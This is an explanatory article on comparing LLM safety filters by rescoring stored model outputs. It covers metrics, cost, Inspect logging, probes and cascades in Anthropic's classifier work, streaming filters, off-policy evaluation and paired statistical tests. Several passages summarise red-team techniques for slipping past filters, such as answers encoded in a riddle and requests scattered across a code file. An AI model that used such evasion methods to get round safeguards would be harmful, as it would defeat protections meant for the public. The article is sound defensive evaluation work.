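# Reusing stored model outputs to compare safety filters

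## Saving a model's outputs and scoring them with many filters

A safety filter is a program that checks a user's prompt to a large language model, the model's output, or both together, and blocks what looks harmful. Developers add filters because people keep finding prompts that get past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its post *next generation constitutional classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

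A team developing a safety filter usually tries several versions. It might use a larger or smaller classifier, change the training data, or combine two filters, and after each change it wants to know whether the new version catches more than the last. The team can run the model once over a set of prompts, save all the outputs, and pass them through each filter. This takes less compute than rerunning the model to test each version.

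The generator is the model that writes the outputs and the filter will guard. Each filter in the comparison is a candidate. The saved prompts and outputs make up the stored sample, and rescoring means running a candidate over that sample without calling the generator again. Every output needs a label, a judgement of whether it is harmful. The label can come from a person or from a grader, a language model with instructions for judging.

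### The score table

Most filters return a score, here between 0 and 1, and block anything that scores above a threshold the team chooses. The team can put these scores in a table with one row per stored output and one column per candidate filter, then calculate most of what it wants to know about the candidates from the table. Here is an example with five invented outputs and two invented filters.

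| Output | Prompt | Label | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack attempt | harmful | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 2 | attack attempt | harmful | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 3 | attack attempt | harmless (the generator refused) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | ordinary chemistry question | harmless | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 5 | ordinary cooking question | harmless | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Set both thresholds at 0.50. Filter A then blocks output 1 and nothing else, while filter B blocks outputs 1, 2 and 4.

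Recall is the share of harmful outputs that a filter flags. Two of the five outputs are harmful. Filter A flags one of them and filter B flags both, so their recalls are 50% and 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a filter flags. Filter A flags none of the three harmless outputs, so its rate is zero. Filter B flags the answer to the chemistry question, so its rate is one in three.

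The attack success rate is the share of all attack attempts, including those the generator refuses, that end in a harmful output the filter did not stop. The generator itself refused one of the three attempts in the table. One of the three succeeds against A, and none succeeds against B. The rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the filter. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers reduced the rate from 86% to 4.4%, where the 86% is the share of attempts that got past the model's own training.

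At a threshold of 0.50, A misses more harmful outputs and B raises more false alarms, but B is the better filter on this sample. With its threshold raised to 0.70, B still catches both harmful outputs and raises no false alarms. No threshold does the same for A, because A gave the chemistry answer a higher score (0.45) than the second harmful output (0.40). Any threshold low enough to catch that output also blocks the chemistry answer. The comparison at 0.50 didn't show this difference, which is a good reason to save scores and not just verdicts. It is also why a careful comparison first adjusts every candidate's threshold until all of them have the same false-positive rate.

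A team with a full column of scores can also plot recall at every false-positive rate. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for filters against requests about biological weapons. It compared ordinary classifiers of several sizes, versions of the generator with only the last few layers retrained, and probes, small classifiers that read the generator's internal activations instead of its text. It scored them all on the same test prompts, about 6,500 of which were harmful. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the generator.

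They scored each candidate by the area under its curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, which gives low rates more weight. They found recall at any single rate too noisy, and only low rates are useful in production because nearly all real traffic is harmless. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.38% of that traffic, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, turns away 3,800 harmless requests in every million.

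Attack success rates need more care than the other two measures because studies do not all count the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two rates, one based on a single output per request and the other counting a request as a success if any of 392 outputs succeeded. Under the looser rule, a request that works one time in a hundred counts as a success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). A stored sample avoids this problem because every candidate filter is scored on the same outputs with the same counting rule.

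### What the saving comes to

Suppose a team is comparing 40 filters on 5,000 outputs, and each output costs $0.10 to generate and $0.001 for a filter to score. Generating and scoring new outputs for every filter would cost 40 × 5,000 × ($0.10 + $0.001) = $20,200. If the team stores the outputs and reuses them, it pays $500 to generate them and 40 × 5,000 × $0.001 = $200 to score them, for a total of $700. Adding another filter would then cost $5, compared with $505 if the outputs were regenerated.

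Ten cents is a realistic price for a long answer. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so ten cents buys 4,000 tokens. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, cost far more. Running the most expensive of the three models in *EarlyEval* (2026) once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, costs more than $2,200. A team tuning an agent repeats such a run after every change.

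Suppose there are *N* outputs and *K* candidate filters, and each output costs *g* to generate and *s* to score with one filter. Generating and scoring fresh outputs for every filter costs *KN*(*g* + *s*), while reusing one stored set costs *N*(*g* + *Ks*). However many filters there are, reuse can't cut the cost by more than a factor of (*g* + *s*)/*s*. In the example, that limit is 101, and with forty filters the factor is about 29.

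The saving depends on scoring being much cheaper than generating outputs. A ratio of one to a hundred is about right for Anthropic's newest filters, which Anthropic estimates add roughly 1% to compute costs, but its first-generation filters added 23.7%. At 23.7%, the same forty candidates would cost $24,740 with fresh outputs and $5,240 with stored ones, less than a fivefold saving.

When automated judges check long agent runs, scoring the runs can cost more than generating them. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports that 24 such runs cost $14.36 to generate. Checking them once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on which of four verifiers was used. At the highest price, storing the runs would reduce the total cost of testing forty candidates by only about 15%.

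Those verifiers decide whether an agent did its task properly, which is closer to a grader's job than to a filter's. But the $700 doesn't include grading, which the comparison should also count. The team labels 5,000 outputs once if it uses a stored sample, but would have to label 200,000 if it generated fresh outputs for each of forty candidates. If people do the labelling, avoiding the extra labels could well be the larger saving.

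### Separating the two steps in Inspect

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) framework for testing models. It normally generates outputs and scores them in one run. With the option `--no-score`, it stops after generation and writes a log of unscored outputs, which the user can score at any later time with the command `inspect score`. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* recommends separating the two steps for people who are still developing a scorer, because they can rerun the scoring without regenerating the outputs, "saving lots of time and inference costs".

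The scorer can differ from the one used in the original test. The `--scorer` option accepts the name of another scorer or a code file, so a team can wrap a candidate filter in a few lines of code and run the command on the log. If the log already has scores, Inspect adds the new ones beside them unless the user tells it to overwrite the old ones. The guide also has a short Python example in which four grader models score the same log in turn.

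UK AISI's *inspect eval*, the reference page for the command that runs a test, lists an option, `--no-log-samples`, that leaves individual samples out of the log. A team that uses this option will have no stored samples to rescore. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns users to run the scoring command only on logs they trust, because the command runs code named in the log. Scoring another team's stored samples may therefore run harmful code.

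Logging more than seems necessary is worthwhile. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### A stored-data comparison at Anthropic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the compute needed to run Anthropic's safety filters without making them easier to beat. Anthropic trains these filters on synthetic examples that it generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Here the rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One part of the paper compares candidate filters using only stored exchanges, each made up of a prompt and its output.

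The generator was Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the candidate filters were classifiers that read text. The team fine-tuned the small one from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of that size. The third candidate was a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A moving average over neighbouring tokens keeps a single unusual token from triggering the probe.

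The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the generator already computes. In the paper's example, which uses the Gemma 3 family of open models, a probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion operations per token.

The stored sample held roughly 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful information out of a model. The researchers kept only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. This is stricter than holding out individual exchanges, and better, because people have habits and a filter trained on half of one person's attempts will probably score misleadingly well on the other half. The researchers also limited the exchanges to 20,000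 tokens of context.

To label the outputs, a grader checked each one against a rubric, and further model-based checks screened out refusals. In the paper's red-teaming programme, an answer counts as harmful if its rubric score is at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

The researchers then set each candidate's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. This is the same adjustment that made filter B look better in the invented table. Because every candidate refused the same share of ordinary conversations, the researchers could compare them by how many attacks each let through.

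The figure for the best probe, which used all the generator's layers, was about 1.4%, or around a hundred attacks if the denominator is all 7,000 exchanges. This probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. Probes on fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the averaging or without a rule that concentrated training on the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

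Combining candidates helped more. For each pair, the researchers took a weighted average of the two raw scores, *z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain, probably because they tend to miss the same things. Their rankings of the exchanges agreed more closely with each other than the probe's ranking did with the small classifier's. Once the score table has a column for each filter, a team can combine the columns without rerunning any filter and try many combinations in an afternoon.

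The last candidate was a cascade, in which the probe screens every exchange and passes it to the small classifier only if the probe's score is high enough. If the small classifier is used, the system averages the two scores. Otherwise the probe decides alone. The researchers could trade compute against robustness by moving the cut-off. On the stored exchanges, a cascade stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute that the small classifier would need to check all traffic. The small classifier accounts for nearly all of the cascade's compute, so only about one exchange in a hundred reaches it.

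The design is careful, but a few details make the candidates look better than they are. The researchers chose α for each pair by minimising the attack success rate on the test set itself, so every combination was tuned on the data used to score it. This hardly matters for the winning pair, because equal weights did nearly as well. They also counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged the exchange at any point while the generator was writing, although the grader judged the whole output. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may underestimate the attack success rate, presumably because a late flag can come after the harmful part has reached the user. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests at a higher rate, so setting equal budgets on WildChat did not make them equal for chemists.

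Stored outputs are also harder to rescore with a probe than with a text classifier. A text classifier needs only the text, but a probe needs activations, which take up a lot of storage. When the researchers trained their probes, they found that moving saved activations in and out of storage took so long that it was better to recompute them. The generator therefore has to process the stored text again for a probe, though it doesn't have to generate anything. Processing input is cheaper than generating output. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens, a fifth of the output price.

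In addition to using stored exchanges, Anthropic tested its final system with live red-teamers and on production traffic. There are two reasons to run these further tests. The first is that scores on stored exchanges may not be valid. They show how a filter rates text that already exists, but the exchange would have gone the same way with that filter in place only under certain conditions.

The sample may also favor some candidates over others. All of them are tested on the same exchanges, but the people who produced those exchanges were attacking a particular system. In the 2025 comparison, the red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the filters that would later run over their prompts, and Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might hold up relatively worse under direct attack. Labels can also bias a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge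 with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still make one look safer than the other if it errs towards "harmful" on one and towards "harmless" on the other.

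## When a stored output can stand in for a fresh one

Rescoring gives a candidate filter the same scores it would have received in a live run on the day the team collected the sample, if two conditions hold. The team must have saved everything the filter reads, and the filter's action must not change what the generator writes.

Most generators choose each token partly at random, so a fresh run on the same prompt usually gives a different text from the stored one. Both texts are random draws from those the generator might have written. The stored output is a fair substitute for a fresh one if the generator would have been just as likely to write it with the candidate filter in place.

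### What a record needs

For each stored output, a team should save the full prompt and everything else in the generator's context, the whole output, the generator's version and settings, the filter in use at the time, and how the item entered the sample.

The prompt matters even for a filter that judges outputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past Anthropic's earlier output filter by having the generator answer in a code that only the prompt explains. In one example, a riddle renames the ingredients of hydrochloric acid, and the answer explains how to mix "sun's fire" with "sea's gift". The answer alone gives a filter little evidence of harm. Anthropic's replacement reads the prompt and output together, and it roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. A team that had saved only the outputs couldn't have tested the replacement fairly.

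Other attacks in the same paper scatter a request across the functions of a long code file, so the record must include the whole context, not just the last message. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what people need to know before they interpret a log. For a chatbot, the list includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation and any safety filters. For an agent, it also includes the tools, the error messages and the program that runs the model in a loop.

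The record should also show whether the user or the model wrote each text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gave the same texts to four filters, once as the user's message and once as the model's reply. All four did better when the text was the reply. The difference was largest for WildGuard, an open filter, whose AUROC rose by 0.32 on average. (AUROC is the chance that a filter scores a random violating text above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On one dataset, WildGuard was close to guessing when the text was the user's message. A team that saves conversations as plain text and fills in the roles later could therefore reject a good filter by mistake.

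Trimming long items can hide a filter's worst failures. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. At one threshold setting, a simple probe that averages over all tokens missed 30% of the short attacks and all of the long ones, probably because the harmful part of a long prompt barely changes the average. A team that had trimmed the long prompts would have seen only the 30% miss rate.

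Limiting the length of the generator's output has a similar effect. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tested a filter called Jev on a small open model, capped every answer at 120 tokens. These records are complete, but a filter that reacts to detailed instructions has less to react to than it would in full-length answers. The paper gives the filter's version as "jev-latest". Names like that usually point to the current version, so a team that wants to repeat a comparison should record the exact versions of both the filter and the generator.

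For a filter that reads text, the generator's version doesn't affect the score of a saved output, only whether the sample still represents the model in use. A probe's score does depend on the version, because the probe's weights fit the activations of one particular generator. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) draws this contrast. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checking whether the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of the damaging updates, while measuring the false-positive rate at the old threshold on trusted harmless prompts caught most of them. Some updates do little harm. When the generator changed from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two.

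The record should include the incumbent filter because it may have blocked or shortened some outputs, and a team can't score a candidate filter on an output that the incumbent blocked. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, ran a second filter over 2,248 stored records. Of these, 503 had nothing to score because the model's provider had refused the request, and nine more lacked a draft.

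To estimate a rate across all conversations, the team must know how the stored ones were sampled. Suppose it keeps every conversation that the incumbent filter flagged and one in a hundred of the rest. Each stored unflagged conversation then represents a hundred unflagged conversations, so the team must give it a hundred times the weight of a flagged one.

Inspect records much of this by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a log holds the task, the model, the generation settings and each sample's input, output and scores. If someone edits a score with Inspect's own function, the log keeps the old value too. But Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Users have to add the option `--log-model-api` to save the exact text of every request. Interrupted runs also leave logs, so UK AISI tells users to check a log's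 status before they analyse it.

### Saving activations or recomputing them

Recomputing a probe's activations from stored text works because the activations at each token depend only on the tokens up to that point. The recomputed activations match the originals, apart from small rounding differences, if the generator weights are the same and the tokens are exactly the same, including the hidden markers between turns.

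Anthropic recomputed activations because moving saved ones was slower. Kramár and colleagues at Google instead recommend storing activations on disk. They loaded the stored activations once at the start of training because that was easier to build, and they found that it made trying new probe designs much faster. They attribute the difference to how many layers the probes read. Google's probes read a single layer of the generator, while Anthropic's read many, and each added layer increases storage and loading time.

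In the Gemma example, each of the model's 46 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, storing one layer's output takes about 8 kilobytes per token, and storing all 46 takes about 377. If 7,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, one layer's output would take 115 gigabytes and all 46 would take 5.3 terabytes. The text would take less than 100 megabytes.

With the activations on disk, Google could train its probes on much smaller machines than Gemini needs and evaluate them on ordinary processors. The test set of long prompts was still too big for one machine, so the team spread it over many.

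Stored activations also limit the team to the layer it saved. Google saved activations from the layer halfway through the model, so testing a probe on any other layer would require running the model on the text again. Storing the text is therefore safer, as long as the team also keeps the generator's weights. A team that uses the generator through another company's service usually has neither the weights nor the activations, so it can't test probes.

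### Blocking a whole answer or a whole prompt

Some filters read a finished answer and either release it or replace it with a refusal. Such a filter runs after the generator has stopped, so it can't affect what the generator writes. For a single question and answer, running the filter on a stored output is therefore exactly equivalent to running it on a fresh one.

A prompt filter stops the generator from answering the prompts it blocks. Replay is still exact if the team collected the sample with no prompt filter running, so that every prompt has a stored answer. The user gets that answer if the candidate filter allows the prompt, and nothing if it blocks the prompt.

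*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* compared two arrangements on 970 prompts, 250 of them harmless. The first blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or above. The second blocked only those scored at 0.9 or above, passed those below 0.3 straight to the model, and had Jev review the model's answers to the rest. A log from the first arrangement holds no answers to prompts scored between 0.5 and 0.9, which the second needs for its review. If a team let the model answer all 970 prompts once with no filter, it could use Jev's scores for the prompts and answers to work out the results of both arrangements, and of any other thresholds. The model in this study always picked the most probable next token, so a rerun should produce the same text.

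Even when a filter never reads the answer, generating one is useful because it shows whether the attack was a threat or the generator would have refused anyway. Kramár and colleagues count an automated attack as a success only if it gets past the monitor and a grader then finds the response harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) also judges the exchange as a whole. It tested classifiers with and without the response, and almost all of the best one's performance depended on seeing the response. But the researchers had trained their classifiers on both prompts and responses, so one trained on prompts alone might have done better without the response.

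### Cutting off an answer partway

Many filters run while the generator is writing and can stop it partway through. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the process one token at a time. At each step, the filter receives the prompt, the text so far and the new token, and returns "continue" or "block". The filter has no effect on the text until the first "block", so the stored answer is as good as a live one up to that point, and the user would never have received the rest.

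To replay such a filter, the team gives it longer and longer prefixes of the stored answer, a prefix being the text up to some point. Suppose the scores after five successive prefixes are 0.10, 0.20, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.50, the live filter would stop the answer at the third. Someone who scored only the complete answer would record 0.30 and count it as allowed. The score table should hold the highest score over all prefixes:

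*S* = max over *t* of *s*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ … *y*ₜ are the first *t* tokens of the answer. The filter fires at some token in the answer exactly when *S* reaches the threshold, so the team can still try any threshold with one number per output. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests an open output filter this way, counting an answer as flagged if the filter fires at any token. It notes that this test is stricter than scoring complete responses, because the filter must decide before the text ends.

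Taking the maximum raises the scores of harmless answers too, since every prefix is another chance for a false alarm, so the team has to set the threshold using the maximum scores from its harmless sample. It should also check prefixes at the same intervals as the live system. Anthropic's filter reads tokens in batches, so a replay that scored every token might find peaks the live filter would skip.

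The maximum shows whether a filter fires but not when, so the any-flag count that Cunningham and colleagues used can understate the attack success rate. If an answer contains ten steps of a dangerous procedure and the filter fires at the ninth, the tally records a defence because the complete answer is harmful and was flagged. But the attacker already has eight of the steps, which is probably enough to be harmful under Anthropic's rubric.

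A team can bound this error if someone marks where the harm begins in each harmful answer. Suppose 1,000 attacks all drew harmful answers, and the candidate filter flags 850 before the harm begins, flags 120 after it begins and never flags the other 30. The attack success rate is 3% if any flag counts as a defence and 15% if only the early flags count. The true rate lies between the two, and the team can find it by grading the 120 shortened answers. It has to repeat this grading for each candidate, because each one cuts answers off in different places, but it can reuse the marks.

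*NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses and compared the first marked token with the point where each filter stopped the response. Two of the filters, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop responses before anything harmful had appeared. A tally of blocked attacks would count those stops as perfectly timed. The researchers think the filters were reacting to keywords, in which case they would also stop harmless responses that begin the same way. The harmful part was easy to locate in these 300 responses, so results might differ for less clear-cut ones.

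Most test sets make it hard to tell whether a filter detects harm in the response or only reacts to the request. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) observes that unsafe responses usually turn harmful near the start, so both kinds of filter can look equally quick. It introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to test whether a filter avoids flagging a response before harmful content appears. *SentGuard* (2026), a filter that reads sentence by sentence, catches 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41% on safe ones. The 90.5% doesn't show how many of the catches came before the harm began, or how many were reactions to the request.

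### When the next step depends on the filter

Some filters rewrite an answer instead of blocking it. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a moderator (a language model acting as the filter) can allow a draft, attach a warning, redact parts of it or refuse. The researchers rescored the saved drafts with a second moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got 1,664 valid decisions. Gemini allowed 1,643 drafts and refused 21. The original moderator, a Claude model, had warned, redacted or refused on 508 of the drafts Gemini allowed, about 30% of the sample.

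That comparison of decisions is exact and required no new drafts. The stored labels also cover every outcome of the Gemini moderator, because it never warned or redacted. They don't cover the Claude moderator's redacted answers, because each one is a new text that may be less dangerous or less useful than the draft. Someone has to produce and label those answers. The rewriter can start from the saved draft, so the team doesn't have to run the generator again.

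Users also react to what a filter does. If a candidate filter blocks the third message of a stored conversation, the fourth message replies to an answer the user would never have received. A chemistry student might rephrase the question or give up, and an attacker will probably try something else. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers had to show participants warnings to learn how they would react. They audited chatbot replies, hid the findings from participants in the first week and displayed them in the second. A judge model then classified the first message each participant sent after a flagged reply, without being told which week it came from.

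Agents raise the same problem at every step. If a filter blocks a command, the agent gets an error message and may try a different command or abandon the task. The stored run is therefore valid only up to the first point where the candidate filter acts differently from the system used during the recording. The team can still find out exactly where the candidate would first have intervened, but not whether the agent would have finished the task some other way.

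In long runs, the first blocked action tends to come early. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of an agent's actions will interrupt about 10% of harmless runs with 100 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), if its mistakes are independent. At 1%, it will interrupt 63% of them. A team can generate less fresh output by restarting the agent at the blocked action, but this requires a saved copy of the files and the state of the programs at that moment, not just a log of the conversation.

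### Estimating one decision rule from another rule's log

Recommendation systems pose a harder version of this problem. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule, or policy, would have done, using data collected while a different rule made the decisions. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, wanted to compare rules for choosing which article to show visitors to Yahoo!'s front page. For each visit, the log held information about the visitor, the article shown and whether the visitor clicked. If a new rule would have chosen a different article, nobody knows whether the visitor would have clicked on it.

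Li and colleagues' solution, which they call replay, needs a log from a period when the system picked articles at random, each with the same probability. For each logged visit, the evaluator checks whether the new rule picks the article that the visitor actually saw. If it does, the click or lack of one goes into the new rule's results. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit. With *K* articles, each visit has a 1/*K* chance of counting whatever the visitor is like, so the visits that count are a random sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Collecting *T* usable visits takes *KT* logged ones on average. With 20 articles, 10,000 usable visits require about 200,000 logged visits.

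Replay is less suited to evaluating rules that learn as they go. According to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014), a news story lasts between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls throughout. Under replay, a learning rule gets only a fraction of the visits it would have had in that time. This matters less for a safety filter whose weights stay fixed.

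If the old rule made some choices more often than others, the team can weight the logged outcomes by how likely each choice was. This is inverse-propensity weighting:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

For each logged case *i*, *x*ᵢ is the situation, *a*ᵢ is the action the old rule took and *r*ᵢ is the outcome. π₀ gives the probability of that action under the old rule, and π gives it under the new one. Suppose the old rule showed a certain article to a quarter of similar visitors, and the new rule would show it to all of them. Each click on it then counts four times, to make up for the visitors who saw something else. The old rule must have had some chance of taking any action the new rule might take. Otherwise, the log has no outcome to weight for that action.

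A blocking filter needs neither method. It has only two actions, and the label gives the outcome of both.

| Label of the stored output | If the filter allows it | If the filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | the attack succeeds | the filter stops the attack |
| harmless | the user gets the answer | false alarm |

A team with 5,000 labelled outputs can use all of them to evaluate every candidate filter. By contrast, Yahoo!'s log recorded only whether each visitor clicked on the article shown, so replay with 20 articles discards 95% of the log.

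The weighting formula gives the same result. In an unfiltered sample the old rule allowed everything, so π₀ is 1 for every output. For a candidate that always blocks above its threshold, the weight is 1 for outputs it allows and 0 for outputs it blocks. If *r*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, the formula counts the harmful outputs the candidate allows and divides by *n*, as the team would using the score table. The sample contains no blocked outputs, but this doesn't affect the total because a blocked answer adds no harm. For false alarms, the team uses the label to fill in the missing outcome.

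When a filter rewrites outputs, or a conversation or agent run continues after a block, the stored data again lack the outcome of the action not taken. Weighting the stored texts works poorly here because each action is a whole text. A text's weight is its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one, which is the product of the ratios for each token. A 500-token text gets a weight of about 20,000 if the new system makes each token 2% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 2% less likely. The estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on a few texts.

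Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried weighting on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. They adjusted the weights so that a few responses wouldn't dominate, and expected this to make the method work. It ranked pairs of versions correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they generated fresh responses and scored them with a calibrated judge, they ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time on average. Weighting failed because it can't supply responses that the log doesn't contain. For versions that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the new version would typically write. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged responses only when this share is at least 70%, which only near-copies of the old system reached in their tests.

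Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short outputs or for a choice among a few tools, so it might suit an agent that picks from a short list of actions. For longer texts, they recommend generating fresh outputs. But they assume that generating text is cheap and labelling it is expensive, and a team that pays ten cents an output may not find generation cheap.

When labels are scarce, a team can reuse some of them. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human-labelled outputs from an older model to correct an automatic evaluator's scores for a newer model's unlabelled outputs. It matches the two sets of outputs by meaning, so it doesn't need the probabilities that are hidden for many commercial models. The method still needs fresh outputs from the newer model. It could suit a rewriting filter, where generating a new version of a saved draft may cost much less than having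 a person judge it.

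## Comparing two filters on the same outputs

Suppose filter A catches 900 of 1,000 stored harmful outputs and filter B catches 920. Another 1,000 outputs from the same source would give slightly different counts, so B's two-point lead could be due to chance. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

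Both filters scored the same outputs. If they agree on 960 of them, while B alone catches 30 and A alone catches 10, the difference in recall has a standard error of 0.63 points and an interval from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for B's lead. If the two recalls came from separate samples, the standard error would be 1.28 points and the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points. That range includes zero, so B might be no better than A. With separate samples, the team would need about four times as many outputs per filter to get the same precision as with shared outputs.

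### The variance of a paired difference

For each output *i*, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if filter A classifies it correctly and 0 if not, and let *b*ᵢ be the same for filter B. The difference is *d*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ. Its average over all outputs is B's lead, and its variance is

Var(*d*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive when the filters tend to succeed and fail on the same outputs. They usually do, because a plain recipe for a nerve agent is easy for most filters to catch and one disguised as a riddle is hard. When the filters are tested on separate samples, there is no covariance to subtract.

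Because *d*ᵢ can only be 1, 0 or −1, the variance has a simpler form. Let *n* be the number of outputs, *n*₁ the number that only B gets right and *n*₂ the number that only A gets right. The average of *d*ᵢ is (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/*n*. Its square is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, so the average square is (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*n*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

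Var(*d*) = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*n* − ((*n*₁ − *n*₂)/*n*)²

SE = √(Var(*d*)/*n*)

In the example, the variance is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.63 points. The 960 agreements affect this result only through *n*, so it doesn't matter how many of them both filters caught and how many both missed. A team short of labels can therefore start by labeling the outputs on which the filters disagree, because the others can't change which filter is ahead.

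Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired standard error for comparing two language models on the same questions. Each model writes its own answers, so pairing cancels the variation in question difficulty but not the random variation in the answers. When two filters read the same stored outputs, pairing cancels both. If the team generated new outputs for each filter, the generator might refuse a request in filter A's run and comply in filter B's, which would make A look better for a reason unrelated to either filter. Fresh runs on the same prompts would therefore cost more and usually give a less precise comparison.

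Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing for language models across many tests. The paired variance was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is about half the variance from separate samples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems can only detect a difference of at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points.

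The formula also tells a team how large a sample to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(*d*)/δ²

which is a simplified version of Miller's formula. If two filters differ by two points in recall and disagree on 4% of harmful outputs, the team needs about 780 harmful outputs. If they disagree on 20%, it needs about 3,900. It can estimate the disagreement rate by running both filters on a few hundred outputs first.

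Separate error bars don't show any of this. In the example, the interval for recall is about 88% to 92% for A and about 90% to 94% for B. Because the intervals overlap, someone who saw them on a chart would probably conclude that the filters are tied.

### McNemar's exact test

If two filters are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did.

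*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Doctors checked 21 children for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Thirteen had the same result both times, seven had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The test drops the thirteen and treats the other eight as fair coin tosses. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, one has no heads and eight have exactly one, so the chance of one head or fewer is 9/256, or 3.5%. The exact test doubles this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, which gives a *p*-value of 0.070. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the change could be due to chance.

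The exact test is too cautious with small samples. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level is allowed to wrongly report a difference up to 5% of the time, but the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. As a result, it also misses real differences more often than necessary.

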